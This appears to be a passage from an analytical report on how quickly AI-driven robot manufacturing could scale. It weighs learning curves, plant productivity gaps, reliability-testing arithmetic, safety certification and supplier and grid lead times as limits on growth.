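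The disagreement matters little at first. For the first two doublings, a tenfold head start lowers costs more than raising the learning rate from 20% to 40% does, and after three the costs are almost equal. After ten doublings, robots cost $5,000 with the head start and $600 with the higher learning rate.

The head start seems the better assumption for production ramp-up, because in the etching game the expert's knowledge was most useful early on, and the final adjustments required new data however much the player knew. The rope bridge is a better comparison for design, where known physics can replace many failed attempts. A superintelligence that redesigned the robot to avoid a difficult process could do better than either curve. But Forethought's doubling time of about a year already assumes abundant AI labor and better use of machines, so a forecaster who halves it to account for faster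 learning may count some of the gain twice.

### How much better the best plants are

Forecasters can also estimate how much output would rise if every plant were as well run as the best ones. Forethought's estimate of a tenfold gain for workers under AI direction includes a factor of 3 for this, based on the gap Davidson and Hadshar see between top firms and the average firm.

Binder's figure for the same kind of gap is much smaller. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. In Binder's estimate, AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants, the share that earlier research linked to management, research and development, information technology and workers' education. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors. The resulting gain is about 12%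 in a typical manufacturing industry, and Binder assumes 10% elsewhere.

The two estimates differ partly because they compare different firms. In Binder's data, plants at the 90th percentile are about 2.2 times as productive as those at the 10th percentile in the same industry. A threefold gap between top firms and the mean must therefore come from a more extreme group of firms, a comparison across industries or a different measure. If the measure is output per worker, some of the gap comes from extra machinery, which AI can't provide by managing a plant better.

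The estimates also apply to different periods. Davidson and Hadshar describe an economy in which people still do the physical work, so getting more from each worker is valuable. In Binder's economy, robots make labor cheap, so saving labor adds little to growth. Binder assumes that half of the 12% comes from saving labor and half from saving on every input.

Binder's smaller figure is the better guide to what AI could achieve by copying existing plants, because it comes from comparing plants within one industry and excludes differences that management can't change. It could be too low for superhuman AI, which may run a plant better than any today. The laser study is a small example, with final settings 34% faster than the engineer's own. Replacing Davidson and Hadshar's factor of 3 with Binder's 1.12 would reduce their unrounded total from 12 to about 4.5. Even if AI closed the whole 50%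 gap, the total would be 6.

So far, AI has produced much smaller gains in factories. *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Morikawa, 2026) found that 34% of workers in the Japanese machinery industry used AI at the end of 2025. They used it for 12% of their tasks on average and became about 4% more productive. If those tasks took 12% of working time and AI did them instantly, productivity would rise by only 14%. Among firms in general, those that invested more in AI gained roughly one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, according to a working paper by Tania Babina and colleagues summarized in *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026).

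*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of American plants used any AI in 2021. Plants that adopted AI lost productivity at first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), the same team found that an increase of one standard deviation in AI use went with 1.3% lower productivity, even after allowing for many other differences between plants. A method meant to isolate the effect of AI gave a loss of about 44%, but only for plants on the margin of adopting it. Early adopters later grew faster on average.

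These plants used older AI, mostly for prediction, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about superhuman AI, but the causes are more informative. Inventories of half-finished goods rose, and older plants dropped management practices that had worked well, which explains about half of their productivity loss. Younger plants did better. A robot factory designed around AI from the start has no old routines to lose, so it should be less exposed to this disruption than a converted car factory.

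## Physical testing and certification

A well-tuned production line can produce robots that work on the first day and break after four months. Before building hundreds of thousands of robots, the maker needs to know how long they last, and governments want evidence that they won't injure anyone. Much of the evidence on both questions comes from running the robots.

### How many hours it takes to show reliability

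Engineers usually describe the reliability of repairable machines by their mean time between failures, which is the machines' total running time divided by the number of failures. This is an average, so a robot with a figure of 20,000 hours may fail sooner. If 1,000 such robots run without a break, their owner should expect about 440 failures a year, or more than one a day.

The simplest way to demonstrate such a figure is to run some robots for a set time and see no failures. If failures come at a constant rate, the chance that *n* robots all run for *T* hours without failing is e^(−nT/M), where *M* is the mean time between failures. A robot that only just misses the target should rarely pass, so engineers set this chance to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence they want. That gives the number of device-hours (robots multiplied by hours):

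nT = −ln(1 − C) × M

NASA (2023) workshop slides on electronics give the same rule as an upper limit on the failure rate. For 20,000 hours at 90% confidence, the test takes 2.3 × 20,000, or about 46,000 device-hours. That is more than five years on one robot, or 19 days on 100 robots.

Good robots often fail this test. A robot that exactly meets the 20,000-hour target has a 10% chance of passing, and one would have to be about 22 times as reliable as the target to have a 90% chance. Test planners therefore often allow one failure and run the test for longer. STAT T&E COE (2013), a test-planning center at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a "three times rule", under which engineers test for three times the required figure and accept one failure, which gives 80% confidence. At 90% confidence with one failure allowed, the robot test takes about 78,000 device-hours, or 32 days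 on 100 robots, and a robot 7 times as reliable as the target would usually pass.

Superhuman AI could design a robot that beats the target by a wide margin and passes the test on the first attempt. It can't reduce the number of test hours needed unless it has other evidence, such as records from an older robot with the same motors. The target could also be set lower where robots are cheap and other robots do the repairs. In that case, 2,000 hours between failures might be good enough, and testing 100 robots could show that in two days.

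### Wear that appears only with age

The formula treats robots and hours as interchangeable. Reliability Analytics' *MTBF Test Time Calculation* explains that testing one unit for 100 hours is equivalent to testing ten units for 10 hours each, but only if nothing wears out. After 19 days, each of the 100 robots has run for 460 hours. If an elbow gear wears through at 4,000 hours, all 100 robots pass the test, but every robot the company sells breaks down within six months of nonstop work.

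To allow for wear, engineers often use the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a part survives to age *t* is e^(−(t/η)^β). Here η sets the typical lifetime and β describes how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant when β is 1 and rises with the square of age when β is 3. A test with no failures then takes

T = η × (−ln(1 − C)/n)^(1/β)

For an average life of 20,000 hours at 90% confidence, the test times are very different:

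| Robots on test | Constant failure rate (β = 1) | Wear (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 19 months |
| 100 | 19 days | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 8 weeks |

On a single robot, the wear test is shorter, because parts subject to wear rarely last much longer than average. But with β = 3, cutting the test to a tenth of its length takes a thousand times as many robots. ReliaWiki's *Reliability Test Design* notes that engineers also have to assume a value of β beforehand. A test without failures doesn't show whether that value was right.

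Fast growth makes hidden wear more expensive because more robots are built before the wear is found. At its target of 20,000 robots a week, Tesla's line would build about 480,000 before the first one reached 4,000 hours of nonstop use. If the number of robots doubles every six months, half are less than six months old, and their owners know little about how the design ages.

### Making parts age faster

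Engineers can shorten the wait by making parts age faster than they would in use. Heat speeds up many chemical processes that destroy electronics, such as corrosion and the slow movement of atoms through metal. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

*Eₐ* is the activation energy, the energy barrier the process has to overcome. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvins. For example, a circuit that normally runs at 55 °C (328 K) might be tested in an oven at 125 °C (398 K), with an assumed activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, which is common for electronics. The reciprocals of the two temperatures differ by about 0.000536, and 0.7/*k* is about 8,120, so the exponent is about 4.35 and the factor is about 78. The oven can therefore reproduce 20,000 hours of use in about 11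 days.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.5 electronvolts the acceleration factor is only 22, and the same 11 days would represent about 5,700 hours of use. Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures, as NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* describes in its chapter on acceleration models. But this takes longer because parts fail more slowly at the lower temperatures.

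Heat does little to reproduce many of the failures that matter most in a robot, such as frayed finger tendons, cables worn by repeated bending, and loose screws. Testers also can't heat a whole robot to 125 °C, because its battery could catch fire and its plastic parts would soften. Escobar and Meeker (2007), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, advise that an accelerated test must produce the same kind of failure as real use. They add that such tests generally examine one fairly simple failure mechanism, because different mechanisms may speed up at different rates.

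A robot maker therefore has to test parts separately. By a standard formula, a ball bearing's life is inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so doubling the load makes it age eight times as fast. Reproducing 20,000 hours of use then takes 104 days. If the maker tests the circuits and bearings at the same time, testing still takes 104 days, even though the circuits are finished after 11.

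Repeating a movement more often than in normal use can also shorten a test. A hand that grasps something every 30 seconds needs almost a year to reach a million grasps, but only 12 days at one grasp per second. This saves the most time for machines that are normally idle. A household robot used for two hours a day ages 12 times as fast if it runs nonstop, whereas a factory robot that already works 20 hours a day ages only 1.2 times as fast. Forecasters usually assume that robots work around the clock, which removes most of this saving.

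Escobar and Meeker warn that too much stress can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. If an overloaded gear tooth snaps, engineers have to find out whether it would eventually have snapped under an ordinary load. If they get this wrong, they either redesign a sound part or leave a fault for customers to discover. The broken tooth also ends the test before ordinary wear can appear, so the engineers have to start again with a lower load and a smaller acceleration factor.

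Superhuman AI could do this work well. It might recognize the cause from the broken surface, or choose a load that never produces the false failure. It could also measure wear before anything breaks. NIST's handbook includes methods for fitting a model to gradual deterioration instead of failures. Suppose the play in a gear grows by 0.02 millimeters in the first 1,000 hours, and the joint works until the play has grown by 0.2 millimeters. At a steady rate, the gear would last about 10,000 hours, and engineers could estimate this after a tenth of that time. The estimate would be too high if wear sped up once the teeth lost their hard surface, and some cracks grow unnoticed until the part breaks. A tenfold reduction in testing time is therefore plausible for gradual wear that engineers already understand, but harder to defend for a new joint.

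### What humanoid robots have shown so far

Published endurance records for humanoid robots are far too short to demonstrate 20,000 hours of operation. The longest factory trial with detailed data is by Figure, an American robot company, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time over 11 months. The Figure 02 model worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. BMW Group gives similar totals.

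Even with no failures, 1,250 hours of operation would show only that the mean time between failures is at least about 540 hours, or 23 days of nonstop work, at 90% confidence. Figure's robots did have failures, which the company calls minimal without giving a number. The forearm failed most often. It had to fit three directions of movement and the electronics into a small space and stay cool. Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of its next model. Figure also set targets of more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions per shift, but Assembly Magazine notes that the company didn't publish how well the robots met them.

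In October 2026, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, announced that a Figure 03 robot had walked on a treadmill for nine days. Schock (2026), in *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03*, reports that it covered 348 miles in about 1.2 million steps and that the test began as a side project to provoke failures. Figure 02 took about as many steps during six months of shifts at BMW, so the treadmill test did the same amount of walking in about one-twentieth of the calendar time.

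But the treadmill test reproduced little else about the factory work. Figure 03 didn't lift sheet metal, so the test put little strain on the forearm, the part that had failed most often at BMW. The robot was also connected to a power cable, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026), so the test didn't show how the battery ages. Nine days without a failure would show only that the mean time between failures is at least 94 hours, at 90% confidence.

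Other recent trials provide more evidence about the robots' abilities than about their hardware. In November 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi ran two humanoids through an eight-hour shift sorting parts at its car factory. It reported no malfunctions, but Neely (2026) points out in *Automation exception logs (robotics)* that Xiaomi wouldn't say how many parts they sorted. In the same week, six humanoids from the Chinese company AgiBot started a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. Four finished, one couldn't get around a full trash bin and walked out of the store, and another couldn't stock shelves.

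Robot makers can correct mistakes like these much faster than they can fix worn parts such as bearings, because new control software can go onto every robot overnight and engineers can test much of it in simulation. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the robots' success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, so the failure rate fell by a factor of almost five in four months.

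### What a robot maker must prove, and to whom

Industrial robots need much less certification than aircraft. In the United States, no federal agency approves an industrial robot before sale, and employers are responsible for worker safety. Buyers commonly expect the robot to meet ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which was last revised in 2025. One part of the standard covers the robot, and the other covers its installation for a particular job.

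The maker has to identify the hazards, build in safety functions such as an emergency stop, and show that these work reliably enough. If people share the robot's space, someone also has to measure how hard it could press on or hit them. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, the 2025 revision absorbed an older document with limits for these forces and pressures. These measurements take days or weeks, much less time than a wear test.

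In the European Union, manufacturers assess most machines themselves. They compile a technical file, sign a declaration that the machine meets the law, and can then sell it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the current rules on January 20, 2027. There is no period in which manufacturers can choose between the old and new rules, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

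The new law requires an outside body to examine machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, which can add months. A maker might avoid this by using a neural network to control the hands and a simple conventional controller for the emergency stop. In a *Joint industry position*, manufacturers asked the European Commission to postpone the examination requirement by at least 24 months so they could adapt. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the EU has separately decided to move the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. This should spare makers a second assessment, but they will have to design robots in 2027 without knowing the final requirements.

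Cutting the power usually makes a bolted-down robot arm safe, but a two-legged humanoid may fall on the person the emergency stop should protect. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stay upright without active control. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, one existing standard excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and a third doesn't apply to industrial sites. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, adds that the existing rules suit predictable machines in controlled surroundings, not robots that make their own decisions in changing ones.

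The new standard, which ISO lists as a committee draft, will cover industrial robots that have to balance actively. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would mean publication in mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. Engineers from many companies discuss the text in multi-day meetings, and smaller groups work on open questions in between. AI could draft the text in an hour and simulate thousands of falls to support it, but the members would still have to agree on it. ISO also gives national bodies 12 weeks to vote on a full draft. Until the standard exists, a maker can usually still sell its robot, but it has to make its own case that the robot is safe.

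### Aircraft as the slow extreme

An airliner can't carry passengers until regulators have approved its design, and the maker has to support the application with flight tests, structural tests and analysis of nearly every system. The Airbus A350 was certified quickly. It first flew in June 2013 and received its European certificate in September 2014, after five test aircraft had flown about 2,600 hours. Boeing's 777X first flew in January 2020, and in October 2025 Boeing postponed the first delivery to 2027. Closer scrutiny after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to the delay, as did physical faults, such as a broken part in an engine mounting that made Boeing stop test flights in 2024.

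The A350 took 15 months to go from first flight to certification, even though it was a fairly conventional design from an experienced company. More test aircraft might have shortened that time, but some tests need particular weather, and each serious fault means a repair and another flight.

Robot makers could borrow an idea from aviation rules, which let manufacturers start deliveries before a long durability test ends. An aircraft's structure weakens over tens of thousands of flights, so engineers simulate those flights by repeatedly bending a complete airframe in a test rig, which can take years. Section 25.571 of the US airworthiness rules lets the regulator certify the aircraft before this test ends. Until the test ends, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has already simulated, so cracks appear in the test airframe well before passengers are at risk.

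### Paperwork, waiting and evidence

Certification takes time because the maker has to write documents, officials have to review them, and someone has to produce the evidence. AI can speed up the writing, and governments can shorten the wait for review by hiring examiners, letting AI do part of the work, or dropping the requirement. Only faster tests can reduce the time needed to produce physical evidence.

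Suppose, for illustration, that certification takes 12 months in three consecutive steps: 4 months of writing, 3 months of waiting and 5 months of tests. If AI does the writing ten times as fast, the total falls to 8.4 months, a speedup of 1.4. If the government also eliminates the wait, the total falls to 5.4 months, a speedup of 2.2, and even instant writing would only reduce it to 5 months. If the tests also run twice as fast, the total falls from 5.4 to 2.9 months, a speedup of about 4 overall.

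Some of the evidence for certification comes from reasoning, and AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce it. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program behaves as its specification requires. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. For one library, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

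A robot maker could use the same method to prove that its stop controller always sends the stop command within ten milliseconds of a sensor signal. Unlike test runs, such a proof covers every possible case. But it assumes that the sensor detects the person and the brakes hold, and engineers have to test both. A proof about a large neural network that controls a robot's movements would be much harder to write, partly because nobody can specify exactly what the robot should do when, for example, it encounters a full trash bin.

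### If governments waived the rules

Forecasts of very fast growth often include a government that sets rules aside, as in the special economic zones in *AI 2027*. South Korea has done this on a small scale. Its safety rules confined industrial robots to fenced areas, making it almost impossible for a humanoid to work next to people. On October 13, 2026, a government committee approved a trial without the usual fences, as 서 (2026) reported in *‘안전펜스’ 갇혔던 로봇, 족쇄 풀려*. The permit covers 20 humanoids from Robros. PCWPlus' *Megjött a jövő* lists their jobs as cleaning parts at a chip company, positioning car body parts, loading scaffold brackets at a shipyard and moving packaging for refrigerated goods.

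The government kept its other safety requirements. Three weeks after the approval, Robros agreed with Safetics, a robot-safety company, to set up a system for checking humanoid safety on site, according to 이데일리's *휴머노이드 안전하게 쓰려면…로브로스·세이프틱스 협력* (2026). Robros has a commercial reason to do this, since one serious injury could end the trial and scare off customers.

South Korea is also writing new rules while it removes old ones. 김 (2026), in *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응*, reports that officials have begun drafting safety and performance criteria for humanoids, which will draw on tests of real robots. The government plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027. A separate bill would create special zones where companies could choose from about 320 exemptions, though the government hasn't counted how many of these are new (김, 2026, *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다*). Even though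 the government is trying to move quickly, it doesn't expect to publish conditions for operating mobile industrial robots without fences until early 2027.

The Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech shows how much time an emergency approval can save. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the large final trial began on July 27. The companies applied for emergency authorization on November 20, and the US Food and Drug Administration granted it on December 11, so the review took three weeks of the 11 months. The trial took almost four months because the companies had to give two doses to most of the roughly 43,000 volunteers and then wait until enough of them had caught the virus. The final analysis included 170 cases, 8 of them among vaccinated people.

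The agency also required about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of the volunteers. Full approval came in August 2021, after longer follow-up. The emergency therefore removed much of the official waiting but not the main test. Faster paperwork and instant review could have saved only a few more weeks. The companies saved more time by running stages in parallel and preparing to manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

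Governments can go further and waive the requirement for evidence too. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, before the large trial had started. The developers still ran the trial because they needed its results to persuade foreign buyers and doctors.

In a robot zone, a waiver could remove outside examinations, official waiting times, required document formats and fences. If no people worked in a factory, its owner could also skip measuring how hard a robot hits a person. The owner would still want to know whether the batteries catch fire, whether the robots drop heavy loads on expensive machines, and how soon the joints wear out. But an owner who doesn't have to pay for damage outside the factory, such as from a chemical leak, has less reason to test for that risk, so a government that cared about the neighbors would keep some rules.

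A self-interested builder might not wait for the tests to finish. At Davidson and Hadshar's figure of $240,000 a year, a humanoid's work is worth roughly $660 a day. Suppose a hidden fault costs $2,000 to repair and stops the robot for three days. The total loss is about $4,000, or six days of work. Delaying every robot by 104 days to finish a bearing test would cost far more, even if the fault were certain to appear, so the builder would start production and run the test at the same time. Waiting would cost less as robots multiplied and their work became cheaper. A fault that destroyed robots or started fires could justify a delay from the beginning.

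Testing in parallel limits the damage if the test robots stay ahead of the working ones in wear, as with aircraft. In the example of the elbow gear that wears through after 4,000 hours, test rigs that age it eight times as fast would reveal the fault after three weeks. By then, Tesla's planned line at full speed would have made about 60,000 robots, compared with 480,000 if the gear aged at the normal rate. The company would then have to design a better gear, change the tooling and repair the robots it had already sold.

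A second factory that copies a robot already tested for wear doesn't have to repeat the test. But if AI redesigns the joints for every generation of robots, each new joint needs its own test, and builders have to choose between a better robot and one whose wear they already understand.

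## Construction and supplier lead times

Once a robot has passed its tests, producing it still requires a factory, which needs machines, electricity and parts from other companies. The most detailed estimate of how fast production could expand is Denain and Rivière's baseline, in which people run the expansion without superhuman AI. It assumes almost unlimited demand for robots and no financial constraints, and it leaves out robots that help build other robots.

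### Growth after a jump in demand

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide. Manufacturers made 81,000 of them in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms, an older product, doubles only about every eight years.

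Denain and Rivière compared yearly production growth before and after six shocks to see how a sudden rise in demand could affect it. American fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks, the factor was 1.4. They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. Output of a four-legged robot that now grows 2.3-fold a year would then grow 3.2- to 5-fold a year, and they estimate that it would double every five to eight months.

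The range leaves out the two most extreme cases. American synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, though the industry started near zero and took four years to build even with wartime money. The growth rate of small piloted drone production rose by a factor of only 1.2 during the war in Ukraine. With so few cases, the range depends a lot on which ones count as comparable. A robot that could replace most manual labor would be worth more than any product on the list, but wartime governments could order whole industries to switch production.

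### Factories and gears

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière's best case for building a factory in China is 6 to 9 months, based partly on this plant. They note that Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months. Western companies typically need two years or more to build a new factory, but they can save time by converting an old one. Denain and Rivière estimate 6 to 10 months for refitting an American car plant, and cite Ford's 8-to-10-month conversion of its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

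So even without AI, a single plant can be converted in close to the five to seven months that *AI 2027* implies. Converting an entire industry is harder because all the suppliers have to change at the same time.

Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that this would require 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff. The floor space figure is optimistic because they assume that the robot maker Agility's factory, which produces 150 to 500 humanoids a year and aims for 10,000, would produce 6,000. That is at least 12 times its current output, although it would match the number of vehicles that car plants make per square foot.

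Parts are a tighter limit than floor space. An electric motor spins fast but with little torque, so a robot's joint needs a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for torque. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one fairly simple humanoid needs:

| Part | Use in the robot | Humanoids a year that world supply allows | Multiple of 2025 humanoid output |
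|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Load-bearing joints, such as the hips | 500,000 | 31 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Elbows | 500,000 | 31 |
| Strain wave reducers | Wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 | 63 |
| Torque sensors | Measuring the load on a joint | 1,250,000 | 78 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measuring a joint's position | 1,250,000 | 78 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turning rotation into a strong push | 1,500,000 | 94 |
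| Ball screws, lead screws | Lighter pushing movements | 2,500,000 each | 156 |
| Motion controllers | Coordinating the motors | 3,750,000 | 234 |
| Servo motors | Driving the joints | 4,545,000 | 284 |

These ceilings assume that nobody else buys the parts, so the actual limits are lower. If Optimus used as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as this design, Tesla's planned line for a million robots a year would need twice the world's current output. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. Cameras, bearings and batteries would not limit production. A million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of current camera production.

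Reducer makers can expand production because their machines work to micrometers, not nanometers, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 in an ordinary market, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock.

Their forecast for 2030 assumes that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when humanoid production might be 200,000 a year, and that companies spend much of 2028 building factories. They think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with the supply of gear reducers. Past demand shocks alone would have suggested 10 to 30 million, so accounting for factory construction and gear supply lowers the estimate by a factor of two or three. The lower estimate still has output rising 25- to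 50-fold in three years under human management.

### Queue and fabrication

A reducer maker that wants to expand has to order grinding machines from a supplier that may have a waiting list. The wait is roughly the backlog divided by yearly output. If the supplier has 300 orders and finishes 100 machines a year, a new customer waits three years, even if one machine takes only three months to make.

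Building each machine faster shortens the wait only if the supplier finishes more machines a year. The supplier builds 100 machines a year and spends three months on each, so it has 25 in progress at any time. If AI cut the work to one month, the supplier could build 300 a year in the same 25 places, and the wait would fall from three years to one. But if the supplier can buy only enough steel for 100 machines a year, the wait will still be three years.

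New orders also add to the backlog. If customers order 150 machines a year and the supplier delivers 100, the backlog grows from 300 to 400 in two years. If the supplier then opens a second plant as large as the first, doubling deliveries to 200 a year, a new customer still has to wait two years.

### Transformers, turbines and chipmaking machines

Power transformers change the voltage of electricity between power stations, transmission lines and large users such as factories. US buyers waited two to four years for one in 2024, compared with months in 2020, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a council that advises the president on infrastructure. The wait has not become much shorter. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites analysts at the accounting firm PwC who put it at up to four years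 for high-capacity units. A survey in the International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* also found waits of up to four years for large transformers, twice as long as in 2021.

Other estimates are lower. *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, from the consultancy Rystad Energy, gives lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. The firm's later *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) mentions waits of over 160 weeks. The figures vary by transformer size and country, but even 12 months is four times as long as fabrication takes.

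Transformer makers also have to wait for parts from their own suppliers. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year lead times for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a conductor through the transformer's metal tank. A company that doubled its assembly space now would soon run out of bushings.

The wait for gas turbines is longer. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, estimates a wait of more than five years for a large turbine and 18 to 36 months for a smaller one. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) quotes a manufacturer whose lead times have grown from two years just after the pandemic to five or more.

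GE Vernova, one of the three big turbine makers, publishes enough data to check the queue formula. Its backlog reached 116 gigawatts in mid-2026, up from 100 a quarter earlier (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The company expected to be producing 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026), which implies a wait of 5.8 years if output stays constant. It plans to reach 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between those targets, the company will work through the backlog by early 2031, and it was in fact taking reservations for 2031. The queue was still growing because customers signed up in one quarter for about as much capacity as the factories make in a year.

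Some of these customers may never need their turbines. In the transcript of GE Vernova's *BofA Global Industrials Conference 2026*, chief executive Scott Strazik said that buyers often pay 20% to 25% of the price to reserve a slot before they have a construction contract. The news site Renewable Energy Industry put the global backlog at only 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, possibly because analysts treat reservations differently. At the yearly capacity it reports, 60 to 70 gigawatts, clearing that backlog would take less than two years, far less than the wait manufacturers quote.

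Chipmakers depend on the Dutch company ASML for the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML ended 2025 with about €39 billion in unfilled orders, after sales of about €33 billion that year, which implies a wait of roughly 14 months. The wait for new machines was probably longer, since a quarter of those sales were services and upgrades. This is shorter than the wait for turbines, but ASML would struggle to expand production suddenly because one supplier, Zeiss, makes the mirrors in these machines. Robot makers can avoid part of this problem by using older chips for motor control, but the AI that directs the robots needs advanced ones.

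### Permits and grid connections

A finished factory also needs a power connection. The grid operator first has to check whether its lines can carry the extra load, and it may have to build new ones. Connection queues last five to seven years in some important markets, according to Rystad Energy. The IEA still considers permits the main cause of delay for new transmission lines, particularly in rich countries. Buyers also wait two to three years for cables, and more than five for some direct-current cables.

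According to Particle News' *IEA says the age of electricity has arrived*, the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* report counted more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for grid connections worldwide. The agency estimates that 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts could connect sooner through regulatory reform and measures such as flexible agreements, in which a customer accepts less power when the lines are full. At least a third of the total would still have to wait, presumably for new equipment in many cases.

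AI could carry out a grid study in hours and write a permit application in minutes, but officials would still have to accept them. A special economic zone could waive the permit. Neither faster paperwork nor a waiver would speed up delivery of the cable connecting the factory to the grid. The factory could instead generate its own power. If it used a gas turbine, it would have to wait for that too, so solar panels with batteries may be faster.

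### Whether a forecast should count the queue

Binder's growth estimates leave out supplier queues, on the grounds that backlogs for aircraft, turbines and transformers reflect how many customers are waiting rather than how long the product takes to build. For a power transformer, the estimates therefore count only the fabrication time of about three months. If the economy grows steadily, suppliers can grow along with their customers, so no long queue needs to form.

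Some queues have shortened this way. American lead times for distribution transformers, the smaller ones that supply streets and buildings, fell from a peak of over 100 weeks in 2023 to 30 weeks in mid-2025, according to EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. But POWER Magazine reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which serve sites such as factories and data centers, to get worse.

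The objection to Binder's method is that a queue shrinks only when orders fall or suppliers add capacity, and new capacity takes time to build. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Hitachi Energy will begin building a $528 million transformer plant in Mississippi in late 2026 and start production in 2029. GE Vernova took the faster route of adding machines to its existing turbine factories. It had installed about 325 by mid-2026 but doesn't expect to raise output from 20 to 30 gigawatts before 2030. The machines come from other suppliers, and Noble says turbine makers also need more castings and skilled workers.

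Part of the delay comes from turbine makers' caution after the dot-com era, when a burst of orders collapsed and left them with idle factories. S&P Global estimates that their expansion plans would raise yearly capacity by only about 30% by 2030. They are planning for electricity demand to grow by a little more than 3.5% a year, the forecast in IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. A government that guaranteed to buy every turbine could probably get them to expand faster, so today's plans don't show how fast capacity could physically grow.

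Forecasts should include the supplier queue for the first few years of a robot expansion, because robot makers would have to buy from today's suppliers. Binder's approach suits a mature robot economy better, since robots could by then be building the suppliers' plants too. Those suppliers would still have to plan far ahead. If demand doubled every year and a new plant took six months to build, a supplier would always need to be adding about 40% to its current capacity. If a plant took two years, the supplier would need three times its current capacity under construction, and a bad demand forecast would quickly bring the queue back.

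Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the transition from today's economy. Machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity and other utilities take more than two years, or about four with realistic construction lags. Binder acknowledges that lags may be longer at first, while builders are still learning to automate their work. But the model doesn't include supplier queues, and utilities, its slowest sector, need transformers and turbines. The first doubling of utilities may therefore take more than four years.

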